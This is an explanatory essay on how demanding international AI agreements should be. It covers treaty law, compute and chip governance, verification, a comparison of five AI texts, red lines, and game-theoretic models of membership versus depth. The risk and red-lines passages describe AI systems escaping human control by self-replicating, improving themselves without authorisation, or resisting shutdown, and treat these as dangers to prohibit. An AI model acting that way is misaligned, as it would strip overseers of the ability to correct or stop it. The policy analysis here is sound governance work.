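# How much an international AI agreement should require: minimal core commitments and substantive obligations

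## International agreements and the AI activities they would govern

An international AI agreement is a set of promises between governments about how they, or the companies on their territory, will build, use or trade AI. Several already exist, but most set out principles that no government has a legal duty to follow. Since 2023, some researchers, campaigners and former politicians have called for treaties under which governments would make developers test their systems before release, limit the computing power used to train them, or control the sale of the chips they run on. Governments and researchers disagree about how much of this an agreement should contain, and whether a short text that many states accept is worth more than a demanding one that few do.

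### Treaties and declarations

A document's title does little to determine whether it is a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on the future of Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development is only a statement of aspirations. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, the difference is whether the governments intended to create legal rights and duties. A treaty must also be in writing, be governed by international law, and be made by parties with the power to make treaties.

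A political declaration lacks that intention, usually on purpose. A government that ignores one may face embarrassment, but no other government can accuse it of breaking a treaty. The line can move over time. States did not originally mean the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 to have binding force, and the United Nations guide lists it among the texts whose provisions either reflected customary law or later became part of it. (Customary law is the body of rules that arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory.)

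### From signature to withdrawal

A state usually joins a large treaty in stages, under rules set by the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The state signs first. If the treaty also requires ratification, signing does not yet oblige the state to carry the treaty out. Until it ratifies, the state must only avoid doing anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. The state accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it. The time between signing and ratification allows the government to win approval at home, often from a parliament, and to pass any laws the treaty requires.

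One state's ratification has little effect until the treaty enters into force. Most multilateral treaties require a set number of ratifications first, and some require that certain states be among them. If the treaty sets no condition, every state that negotiated it must consent. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. Negotiation can also be slow. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, notes that more than ten years passed between the first United Nations discussions on supervising nuclear material and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and he doubts that states will have that long with AI.

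A state is a party to a treaty if it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. A party must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A state that is not a party has no obligations under the treaty unless it agrees to them.

A state can also join a treaty without accepting all of it by making a reservation, a statement on signing or ratifying that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. Some treaties forbid reservations altogether, and the Vienna Convention rules out any that conflict with a treaty's object and purpose. A reservation also changes the other parties' obligations toward that state to the same extent. If an AI treaty required parties to report serious accidents to each other, and one country joined with a reservation against that duty, the other parties would not have to report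 accidents to that country either.

A party can leave a treaty by following its exit clause, if it has one, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party may withdraw without that consent only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. If one party commits a serious breach that radically changes the position of all the others, each of them may suspend its own performance. Lawyers usually have disarmament treaties in mind for this rule, but a shared limit on AI training would probably qualify, since a state that secretly broke the limit could gain an advantage over those that kept to it.

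### Who builds advanced AI, and with what

Baker observes that corporate labs design nearly all of the most powerful models and train them on commercially produced chips in commercial data centres. Because the parties to a treaty are states, it would govern these companies indirectly, through laws that each state passes to oblige its own developers to comply. Negotiators could try to bind corporations directly, which is unusual in international law, but Baker expects that enforcement would still fall mainly on states.

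The companies are mostly in two countries. *Research and Development*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China in 2025. The two countries' best models are close in quality. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) put the best American model's lead over its Chinese rivals at 2.7% in March 2026.

Frontier AI developers need computing power, or "compute", above all. During training, software adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Models with more training compute have tended to be more capable, so compute is an attractive first filter for risk. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*,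 give the example of the European Union's AI Act, which places general-purpose models in a "systemic risk" category when their training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A known weakness of the filter is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model today may miss some in a few years. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, which would be a hundredfold over four. Chip supply is growing too. *AI chips*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A treaty with a fixed limit and a slow amendment procedure would quickly become outdated.

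Compute comes from specialised chips, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes as the most important physical input to AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading ones. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

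Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, so it understates what Chinese companies can use. The same source reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. A rule for chip owners would therefore apply first to companies like Microsoft or Google, while a rule about training would apply to whoever ran the training, perhaps on rented machines in another country. A rule for chip owners would also affect many parties who aren't frontier developers, since most of the world's AI compute probably goes to others, as Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't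 use most AI compute*.

The chips sit in data centres, which are hard to hide because they are large buildings with heavy power supplies. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Data centres also vary greatly in size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

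Developers need skilled people too. The United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers, though Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has dropped 89% since 2017. Skilled people are much harder to regulate by treaty than hardware, because inspectors can count chips but have no comparable way to measure what a researcher knows.

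Many proposals start from compute because it is the only physical input to training among the three main ones, which are compute, data and algorithms. According to Baker, governments can therefore count chips, track them, and withhold them. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone who has them can copy them.

### The risks that proposals address

Criminals, terrorists or hostile governments could misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks, mass-produce fake content, or help make biological and chemical weapons. Another risk is loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against the wishes of the people who run it and they cannot stop it. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely or how near this is, but some experts think it could end in "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The risks of military use include a malfunction in a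 system connected to the command of nuclear weapons. AI can also harm people's rights even when it works as intended, for instance when a state uses it to score citizens on their behaviour or to predict from biometric data who will commit a crime.

Different risks call for rules at different stages of AI development and use. Baker separates controls on particular uses of AI, on how companies develop it, and on inputs such as chips. A ban on uses is simple and suits deliberate misuse and abuses of rights. It does little about a system that fails unexpectedly during a permitted use, and it is weakest against loss of control, where the danger may come from a system that nobody has put to a forbidden use. To address those risks, states would have to regulate development, for example by requiring safety tests, making companies guard a model's weights against theft, or having governments notify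 each other before a very large training run begins. Controls on inputs can support either kind of rule, since states could refuse chips to a country that breaks the agreement or declines to join.

### Why a state would want others to be bound

Even if a government regulates its own companies, an AI accident or attack elsewhere can still reach its citizens. For example, if one country requires strict testing and another requires none, a company in the second could release a model that helps amateurs find flaws in hospital software. Hospitals in both countries would then be exposed, because the first country's testing rules didn't apply to that company. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage AI risks even inside the country that adopts it, because people can use AI products across borders and the harm can cross borders too.

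Rivalry between states is a further reason for an agreement. A state may avoid burdensome safety rules because it fears that a competitor without them will pull ahead in wealth or military power. If the competitor accepts the same rules, each side can adopt them without giving the other that advantage. Rivalry can also hinder an agreement, since a state has less reason to accept limits if it believes it is winning, or to keep them if it suspects its rival of cheating. In 2024, Baker thought binding rules were unlikely in the near term, partly because the United States and China have long been reluctant to accept international law that touches their sovereignty or national security. He added that a sudden jump in capabilities or a serious incident could change this quickly.

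### Verification

Verification is how parties to an agreement address suspicions of cheating, by checking that others keep their commitments. Nuclear safeguards are the standard example. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium to the IAEA, whose inspectors visit the plants, weigh and sample the material, and compare the results with the state's own accounts. Seals and cameras help them detect if someone opens a store between visits. Material missing from the accounts is enough to raise the alarm, even if inspectors have not found a bomb.

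Chips could in principle be tracked in a similar way. In a study of trade data, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a mismatch consistent with smuggling. But outside estimates are still imprecise. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips were smuggled into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute. Inspections that left this much uncertainty would not reassure the parties to an agreement.

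Counting chips also doesn't show how they are being used. The same hardware can train a new model or run an existing one, and the treaty may restrict only training. Baker suggests that future technology may let inspectors monitor how individual chips operate. Until that works and rival governments trust it, verifying a training limit would require other evidence, such as company records or access to data centres. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across the major geopolitical divides to be very difficult.

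### The first instruments, and what they left open

Governments began with voluntary texts, which needed no verification because they imposed no legal duties. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, issued its AI Principles in 2019. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that all 38 members, ten other states and the European Union have adopted them. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021 with a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that applies to all 194 of its members. In 2023 the Group of Seven industrial democracies produced the Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct for advanced AI. These texts carry some moral weight, and Hoxtell credits them with giving later laws a foundation, but they have no means of enforcement.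 The Council of Europe opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, while political leaders have continued to issue declarations at summits.

Anyone who wants to go further has to decide how much an agreement should require of the states that join it, and who should supply money or trained staff or give up some AI development. They also have to consider whom it would bind in practice, since a few companies in two countries do most of the work that worries everyone else.

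## What makes a commitment minimal or substantive

People who ask for a "minimal" AI agreement can mean different things. Baker argued for a "minimally viable" agreement between a few states, because a small group can agree faster. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign for a few worldwide prohibitions, seeks to have every state join and inspectors check that they comply. A minimal agreement could also be a statement of principles that requires very little of its signatories. A government could sensibly support any one of these and oppose the other two.

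The terms "minimal" and "substantive" cause confusion because an agreement can be minimal in one respect and substantive in another. The five properties that matter most are scope, legal force, precision, delegation and depth. Scope is the range of activities, systems and actors that an agreement covers. For example, a treaty about AI in nuclear command has a much narrower scope than one about AI and human rights.

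### Legal force, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets out the usual scheme, which describes three ways in which an international commitment can be more or less like law. Obligation, or legal force, is how far a commitment legally binds states. Precision is how clearly the rules define the conduct they require or forbid. Delegation is how much authority states give to a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make new rules. Each of the three "can vary independently".

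To show this, Abbott and colleagues rate each property as high or low, which gives eight combinations, and they find real arrangements for all eight. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three properties. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is binding and precise but delegates little. The 1985 ozone convention that preceded it was also binding, but most of its commitments were general. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was fairly precise, but its drafters stated that it was not legally binding.

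Legal force also varies within binding treaties, because drafters can soften a duty without removing it. The United Nations climate convention requires parties to act on emissions but lets them take into account their own "development priorities, objectives, and circumstances". The International Monetary Fund's founding articles require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies. Most arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. If an AI treaty required safety tests "where consistent with national security", a government could exempt the laboratories it considered most important.

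Vague wording causes more trouble in agreements between states than in domestic law. A legislature can forbid "reckless" driving and leave the courts to work out what that means. Most international agreements have no such court, so governments interpret their own vague promises, often in their own favour. If an agreement sets up a body with the authority to interpret it, vague wording gives that body more power. In 1998 the United States wanted to limit the authority of the planned International Criminal Court, so it pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense".

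### Depth

An agreement could rate high on all three properties and still require almost nothing. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave the content and strictness of rules out of their scheme, since a non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty. In their example, drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean ten below normal. A "drive slowly" sign would bring them down to 40, while a precise limit of 55 would not change their speed.

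Whether a commitment is minimal or substantive depends on its depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define depth as the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They needed this measure because states can easily comply with a treaty that requires little, so a good compliance record may prove little.

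Nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation when states signed or a projection of the trend up to that point, and admit that both are crude. For AI, the two can give opposite answers. Suppose a country's largest training run uses 4 units of compute, the figure doubles every year, and a treaty caps runs at 5 units. The cap requires no reduction from today's level. But if the trend continued, the largest run would use 8 units next year and 16 the year after, so the cap would cut its expected compute by over a third in the first year and over two-thirds in the second. Two governments could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the cap is shallow or deep.

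Depth is also different from value. Downs and colleagues point out that some policy areas offer less room for cooperation than others, and that their measure understates the depth of cooperation in those areas. An emergency line between two governments' AI officials would hardly change what either government does from day to day, but it could stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

A substantive obligation must be precise enough that an outsider can tell whether a state has met it, and deep enough to require conduct the state would not otherwise have chosen. A treaty can be fully binding and contain no such obligation.

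### Hard cases

A treaty might have a single operative sentence: no party shall permit anyone to train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Its scope would be narrow because it covers one activity, but it would be extremely deep because the parties would have to stop work that leading companies do routinely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, proposed this limit in a draft treaty published in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit. The depth comes entirely from the number. With a limit of 10³⁰ FLOP, the sentence would be just as precise, but it probably wouldn't oblige anyone to change anything for several years.

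A long declaration can cover many subjects without legally requiring much. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is one example. It calls for prohibiting social scoring and mass surveillance, but a government that ran a mass surveillance system could have adopted it and kept the system running without breaking any legal duty.

A short treaty that creates a powerful body is minimal only in its text. Three articles would be enough to set up an agency, let it limit training, and oblige the parties to comply. The treaty would contain no limits when signed, and how much it eventually required would depend on the agency. The competition rules of the European Economic Community developed in a similar way. Most of them were imprecise in the founding treaty, but the Community's courts and institutions turned them into a detailed body of law.

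Before joining such a treaty, a government would want to know who can overrule the agency. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body can update the training thresholds, but any member of an Executive Council can veto the change. The council's only initial members would be the United States and China, so those two countries would keep control of their own obligations. A country that joined later without a council seat would have to accept limits that others could tighten.

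Finally, a duty can be binding but have no depth because it repeats what the law already requires. As an example of a hard legal rule, Abbott and colleagues cite an article of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations that makes an embassy's archives inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". They also list the convention among the leading examples of treaties that write down and develop customary law. To the extent that states already respected each other's archives, the article required nothing new of them. A duty in an AI treaty would likewise lack depth if it required parties to respect, when they use AI, the human rights treaties they had already ratified. Such a duty might still be useful, since it would stop a government from arguing that the old law doesn't apply to the new technology.

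### Five AI texts compared

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only binding treaty of the five. The Council's ministers adopted the text in May 2024 (Council of Europe, *Explanatory Report*, 2024). The convention covers the entire life cycle of AI systems (VOV World) and applies to the use of AI by both public authorities and private actors (Stoyanova, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

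The other texts are more recent. In February 2026, governments at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, drew up a declaration of 20 principles on military AI. In September, 22 political leaders endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland. On 9 November, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call on AI safety and security, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The table also includes MIRI's draft, which no state has adopted, as an example of a demanding agreement. The ratings are judgements.

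| Text | Scope | Legal force | Precision | Delegation | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Wide: the whole life cycle of AI systems | High: a treaty that binds its parties | Low: general duties that each party fills in for itself | Low: parties consult each other, with no court or inspectorate | Low for states that already protect the rights concerned |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI (2026) | Medium: one sector, but many activities within it | None: a statement of principles | Medium: names practices such as testing and staff training | None: each government supervises its own forces | Low to medium: some governments were uneasy about its specifics |
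| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (2026) | Medium: the most advanced models only | None: a set of requests | Low: no thresholds for testing or intervention | None yet: states would "explore" creating an institution | Low: leaders promise no specific change of their own |
| Paris Call (2026) | Medium: testing, incidents and liability for advanced models | None: a declaration without sanctions | Medium: concrete tasks, but no timetable | Very low: signatories will study a cooperation mechanism | Uncertain: some developers already do part of what it asks |
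| MIRI draft treaty (2025) | Medium: training, chips and some research | High if states adopted it, none now | High: numerical limits on training and chip clusters | High: a technical body monitors sites and updates limits | Very high: it would stop training that is now routine |

The A Coruña declaration suggests that precise wording can deter governments from signing even a text with no legal force. InfoCom's *Οι μεγάλες δυνάμεις απορρίπτουν τη συμφωνία για τα αυτόνομα όπλα* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, whereas about 60 had endorsed milder texts at the two earlier summits. The United States, which had endorsed the earlier texts, declined to sign, as did China. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that some countries were uncomfortable with endorsing more specific policies. But the report also cites tension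 between the United States and its European allies, so the wording probably explains only part of the fall.

Strong wording can also make a non-binding text seem more demanding than it is. In the September statement, the leaders call for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" by companies, but the statement does not require any company to test anything. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement creates no global testing regime and that governments would still have to negotiate one.

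Developers of advanced AI models that signed the Paris Call promised to publish what they know about their systems' risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate those systems, and build ways to interrupt their operation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). An outsider could check whether a company had given the experts access. But it would be harder to tell when a company had broken its promise, because the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted.

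### Red lines as a minimal core

One form of minimal core agreement is a short list of red lines, which are bans on uses or behaviours of AI that states consider too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

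The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers suggest more modest steps by that date, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers to launch them. On 24 November 2026, about five weeks before the deadline, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was asking countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year.

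The red lines plan is minimal only in scope. Its organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", but they want any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent oversight body. Such a treaty would combine high legal force and precision with considerable delegation.

The organisers offer ten examples of red lines but endorse no specific one, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They also report that participants in six workshops in five countries repeatedly identified the same six areas of risk, such as offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control. Agreement on these areas is encouraging, but it is much easier than agreeing on where to draw the line within each one.

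According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, a usable red line requires policymakers to first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable conduct, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. The essay also separates red lines on uses, which restrict people, from red lines on behaviours, which restrict how a system acts regardless of what a user tells it to do. For example, a state might forbid the police to use AI for mass surveillance, or require developers to build systems that refuse to carry it out for anyone.

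Of the campaign's ten examples, the ban on systems that deceive people into thinking they are dealing with a human is probably the easiest to police. Once negotiators define disclosure, anyone can use a service and see whether it discloses that it is a machine. For the line on children's safety, an inspector can check whether a company carried out a required impact assessment, and many countries' criminal laws already define child sexual abuse material. But "manipulative" interactions with minors are much harder to define, and the organisers warn that the harm may build up gradually.

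Governments would be the likely violators of the lines on nuclear command, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so other states would need evidence that governments usually keep secret to check compliance. Negotiators would also have to define where advice ends and delegation begins in nuclear command. A system that identifies an incoming attack and leaves an officer two minutes to respond may, in effect, have made the decision. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, so for them this line might restate an existing promise. The line on autonomous weapons depends on the phrase "meaningful human control", and negotiators would have to decide whether an operator who approved a list of targets hours earlier has such control. They would also have to set a threshold for when surveillance counts as "mass" surveillance.

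Several lines depend on a comparison. A ban on systems that facilitate weapons of mass destruction needs a baseline, because even a chemistry textbook helps a little. Inspectors would have to measure how much further someone gets with the system than without it, and they could not safely publish all the details. The persuasion line applies to systems that demonstrably persuade better than human experts and that someone uses to manipulate large populations. To prove a breach, an accuser would need a test comparing the system with skilled people and evidence of how the operator used it. The cyber line covers, among other things, systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A laboratory test of one model couldn't establish this, because it also depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws.

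The remaining two examples concern loss of control. The OECD site's essay describes self-replication as easier to define than "power-seeking", because copying is an identifiable action. But the campaign's version also covers systems capable of "significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. Negotiators would need a measure of improvement, and a rule for systems that an engineer has given standing permission to edit their own training code. The last prohibition covers systems that nobody can immediately shut down once humans lose control. A developer could demonstrate a shutdown in a drill, but the drill would prove little if copies were running on machines the developer did not know about.

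The burden of proof matters as much as the definitions. The essay would require developers to prove in advance that their systems will comply with the prohibitions, and it concedes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot. If a treaty adopted that rule, a few short prohibitions could keep many of today's systems off the market, which would make them about as demanding as a limit on training. If other states had to prove a breach after it happened, the same prohibitions might prevent very little.

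So it matters whether a proposed minimal agreement would have few duties or weak ones. An agreement with few duties may be easier to negotiate and check, and it can still require a great deal, but it leaves many risks uncovered. An agreement with weak duties can cover every risk and leave each government free to adapt, but it may not change what anyone does.

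## Whether wide membership requires weak duties

Many treaty scholars think an agreement can have many members or demanding duties, but seldom both. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* traces the idea to the economist Scott Barrett, who predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would be either "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow". Negotiators argued over this trade-off when they drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention.

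The argument has five premises:

1. No state has to join a treaty, and no higher authority will make a member keep it.
2. States differ in how much restraint they are willing to accept.
3. Every member takes on the same duties, so a reluctant state joins only if the duties are light enough for it.
4. A state that stays outside still benefits from the members' restraint.
5. The more a duty demands, the more a state gains by staying out or cheating. A deeper treaty therefore needs heavier penalties, which states are reluctant to impose or accept.

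If all five hold, each reluctant member that joins pulls the standard down, and each rise in the standard drives members away.

### What a good compliance record can hide

States keep most of their treaties, usually without anyone having to punish them. Abram and Antonia Chayes, among other scholars, concluded that punishment matters little. In their view, states mostly break rules because the wording is unclear, they lack the means to comply, or circumstances have changed, so the remedy is discussion and practical help. If they are right, a demanding AI treaty could keep many members without severe penalties.

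Downs and colleagues object that the record of compliance is biased, because states may avoid treaties that would be hard to keep. They imagine a school board member who cuts rehearsals by 75%, finds that the district's orchestras still make few mistakes, and decides that rehearsals were useless, although the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

Some of the best-known treaties fit this account. SALT II, an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%, much as both sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the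 limit.

Downs and colleagues also use a model of two countries that each start with a 100% tariff on the other's goods. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of suspending the deal for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%. Even the threat of abandoning the deal forever cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

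Some treaties fit this argument poorly. START, for example, cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40% with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that such treaties exist, but doubt that START was as deep as it looks, because the baseline for measuring its cuts is what the Soviet system had planned, and that system soon disappeared. Their objection is fair, but it also shows how easily one can defend the theory against a counterexample by disputing the baseline.

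### A treaty among twenty equal states

A state can also avoid a treaty's duties by never joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies agreements that no third party can enforce. Such an agreement is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, 20 equal states can each carry out one unit of restraint, such as holding back a risky training run. A state that does so loses 3.5, and every state, including that one, gains 1. A state acting alone would lose more than it gained, so without an agreement no state restrains itself.

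Now suppose four states agree to act together. Each receives 4 and pays 3.5, for a gain of 0.5, while each of the 16 outsiders receives 4 and pays nothing. The members would rather be outsiders, but none can gain by leaving. If one left, the other three would each receive 3 at a cost of 3.5, so they would stop too, and the state that left would receive nothing.

If a fifth state joined, each member would gain 1.5, but any one of them could leave and receive 4, because the other four would still gain by continuing. The coalition therefore settles at four, although each state would gain 16.5 if all 20 took part.

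| Arrangement | Total restraint | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Change for one member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 states do 1 unit each | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.5, because the coalition collapses |
| 5 states do 1 unit each | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | +2.5 |
| All 20 do 0.2 units each | 4 | 3.3 | none outside | +0.5 |
| All 20 do 0.5 units each | 10 | 8.25 | none outside | +1.25 |
| All 20 do 1 unit each | 20 | 16.5 | none outside | +2.5 |

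If the cost of a unit fell to 1.5, the stable coalition would shrink to two states, since two would be enough to make restraint worthwhile. If it rose to 10.5, the coalition would grow to 11, but full cooperation would then bring each state only 9.5. So voluntary membership is widest when states have the least to gain from cooperation. Barrett similarly concluded from his own models that when many countries share a resource, agreements can do little to improve on what happens without cooperation.

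### When a shallow accord does more

The alternative is to ask less of everyone. If each of the 20 states contributes a fraction *d* of a unit of restraint, the total is 20*d*, which exceeds the four-state coalition's 4 units only if *d* is more than 0.2.

The outsiders require a higher *d*. Each already receives 4 from the coalition's work and would receive 16.5*d* under the shallow accord, so it prefers the accord only if *d* is above about 0.24. If *d* is between 0.2 and 0.24, the accord would produce more restraint overall, but 16 of the 20 states would prefer to leave the work to the other four.

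Even the shallow accord needs enforcement. If the others keep complying, a state that leaves saves 3.5*d* and loses only *d*. A penalty of 0.6 would keep it in at *d* = 0.2, where it gains 0.5 by leaving, but not at *d* = 0.5, where it gains 1.25. This is the link Downs and colleagues drew between depth and punishment. The other 19 could threaten to abandon the accord if anyone left, but at *d* = 0.2 each would give up a gain of 3.1 by doing so, and the leaver might well not believe them.

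Economists disagree about how much such threats can achieve. Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* weakens the usual assumption about rationality somewhat and finds that countries will often do better with a treaty that all of them join, even a shallow one, than with a deep treaty among a few. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) goes further, finding that a climate agreement can be both wide and fully efficient if states interact repeatedly and care enough about the future. This result is less reassuring for AI, because a government that expects a decisive lead within a few years has little reason to worry about what its rivals will do to it in twenty.

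How long an agreement lasts may matter as well as how many states join and how much it requires. In the model presented in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, narrow, deep agreements last a long time while broad, shallow ones are short-lived, though a coalition that starts small can still become large.

### Different duties for different members

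So far every member has had the same duty. When duties are uniform, admitting less willing states can weaken them, as a voting model that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom published in 1998 shows. The model ranks 11 states from most to least willing to cut pollution, and the members vote on one limit for all. If all 11 belong, the middle state, number six, gets its preferred limit. If only the five most willing belong, the middle state is number three, and the limit is stricter.

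Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off between wide membership and strict duties comes from requiring every member to meet the same limit. Suppose two states want a clean sea and a third doesn't much care. The third wants to go on polluting but doesn't want the other two to pollute more, so loosening their limits would not persuade it to join. A treaty that sets strict limits for the first two and a lenient limit for the third, still below its current level of pollution, leaves all three better off.

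His numerical example has five states. Without a treaty, four would each pollute 1 unit and the fifth would pollute 2, for a total of 6. If the four make a treaty without the fifth, total pollution falls to about 3.5. If the fifth joins, it cuts only to 1.34, but the total falls to about 2.2. Three of the others cut to 0.11 each instead of 0.33, because the fifth state's cut gives them something in return. The state that proposes the treaty relaxes its own limit slightly. So adding a reluctant member can lead most of the others to make deeper cuts.

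Gilligan acknowledges, however, that the fifth state would do better still by staying out while the others cut. He rules this out by assuming that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts, a condition real treaties seldom impose. His result therefore addresses the worry that reluctant members weaken the duties, but not the worry that states would rather stay out.

States could fairly easily apply Gilligan's point to AI by taking on different duties. Those with leading developers could accept limits on training, while those with only data centres could promise to report large clusters of chips and refuse to host forbidden training runs. But if a technical standard is useful only when everyone follows the same one, negotiators would still have to set a single level for all. Gilligan's own example of a real trade-off between wide membership and strong duties is the European monetary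 union, where members share one currency.

### What states have ratified

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, all open to every country. They read each text and recorded whether it had certain features, such as numerical targets or provisions for monitoring. They used a regression for count data to estimate how each feature related to the number of ratifications by 2006, controlling for the treaty's subject and how long it had been open.

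Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications than those without. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no statistically significant difference. Treaties with dispute settlement provisions had 29% more ratifications, those with financial or technical assistance for all members had 79% more, and those with assistance aimed at developing countries had 648% more.

That last number is too large to accept without question. Bernauer and colleagues point out that negotiators probably include assistance when a problem requires both rich and poor countries to take part, so some of these treaties would have attracted many members anyway. They also admit that the enforcement provisions may be too weak to discourage states from joining. Their data include only concluded treaties. If governments weakened a text beforehand to attract members, or gave up on a demanding one,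 the study would understate how much strict duties deter states.

The number of ratifications is also a poor measure of how much each member promised. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had 109 ratifications in the data, while the model predicted 64, but only a specific group of countries had emission targets under it. This looks like Gilligan's solution, in which membership is wide but only a few members have demanding duties.

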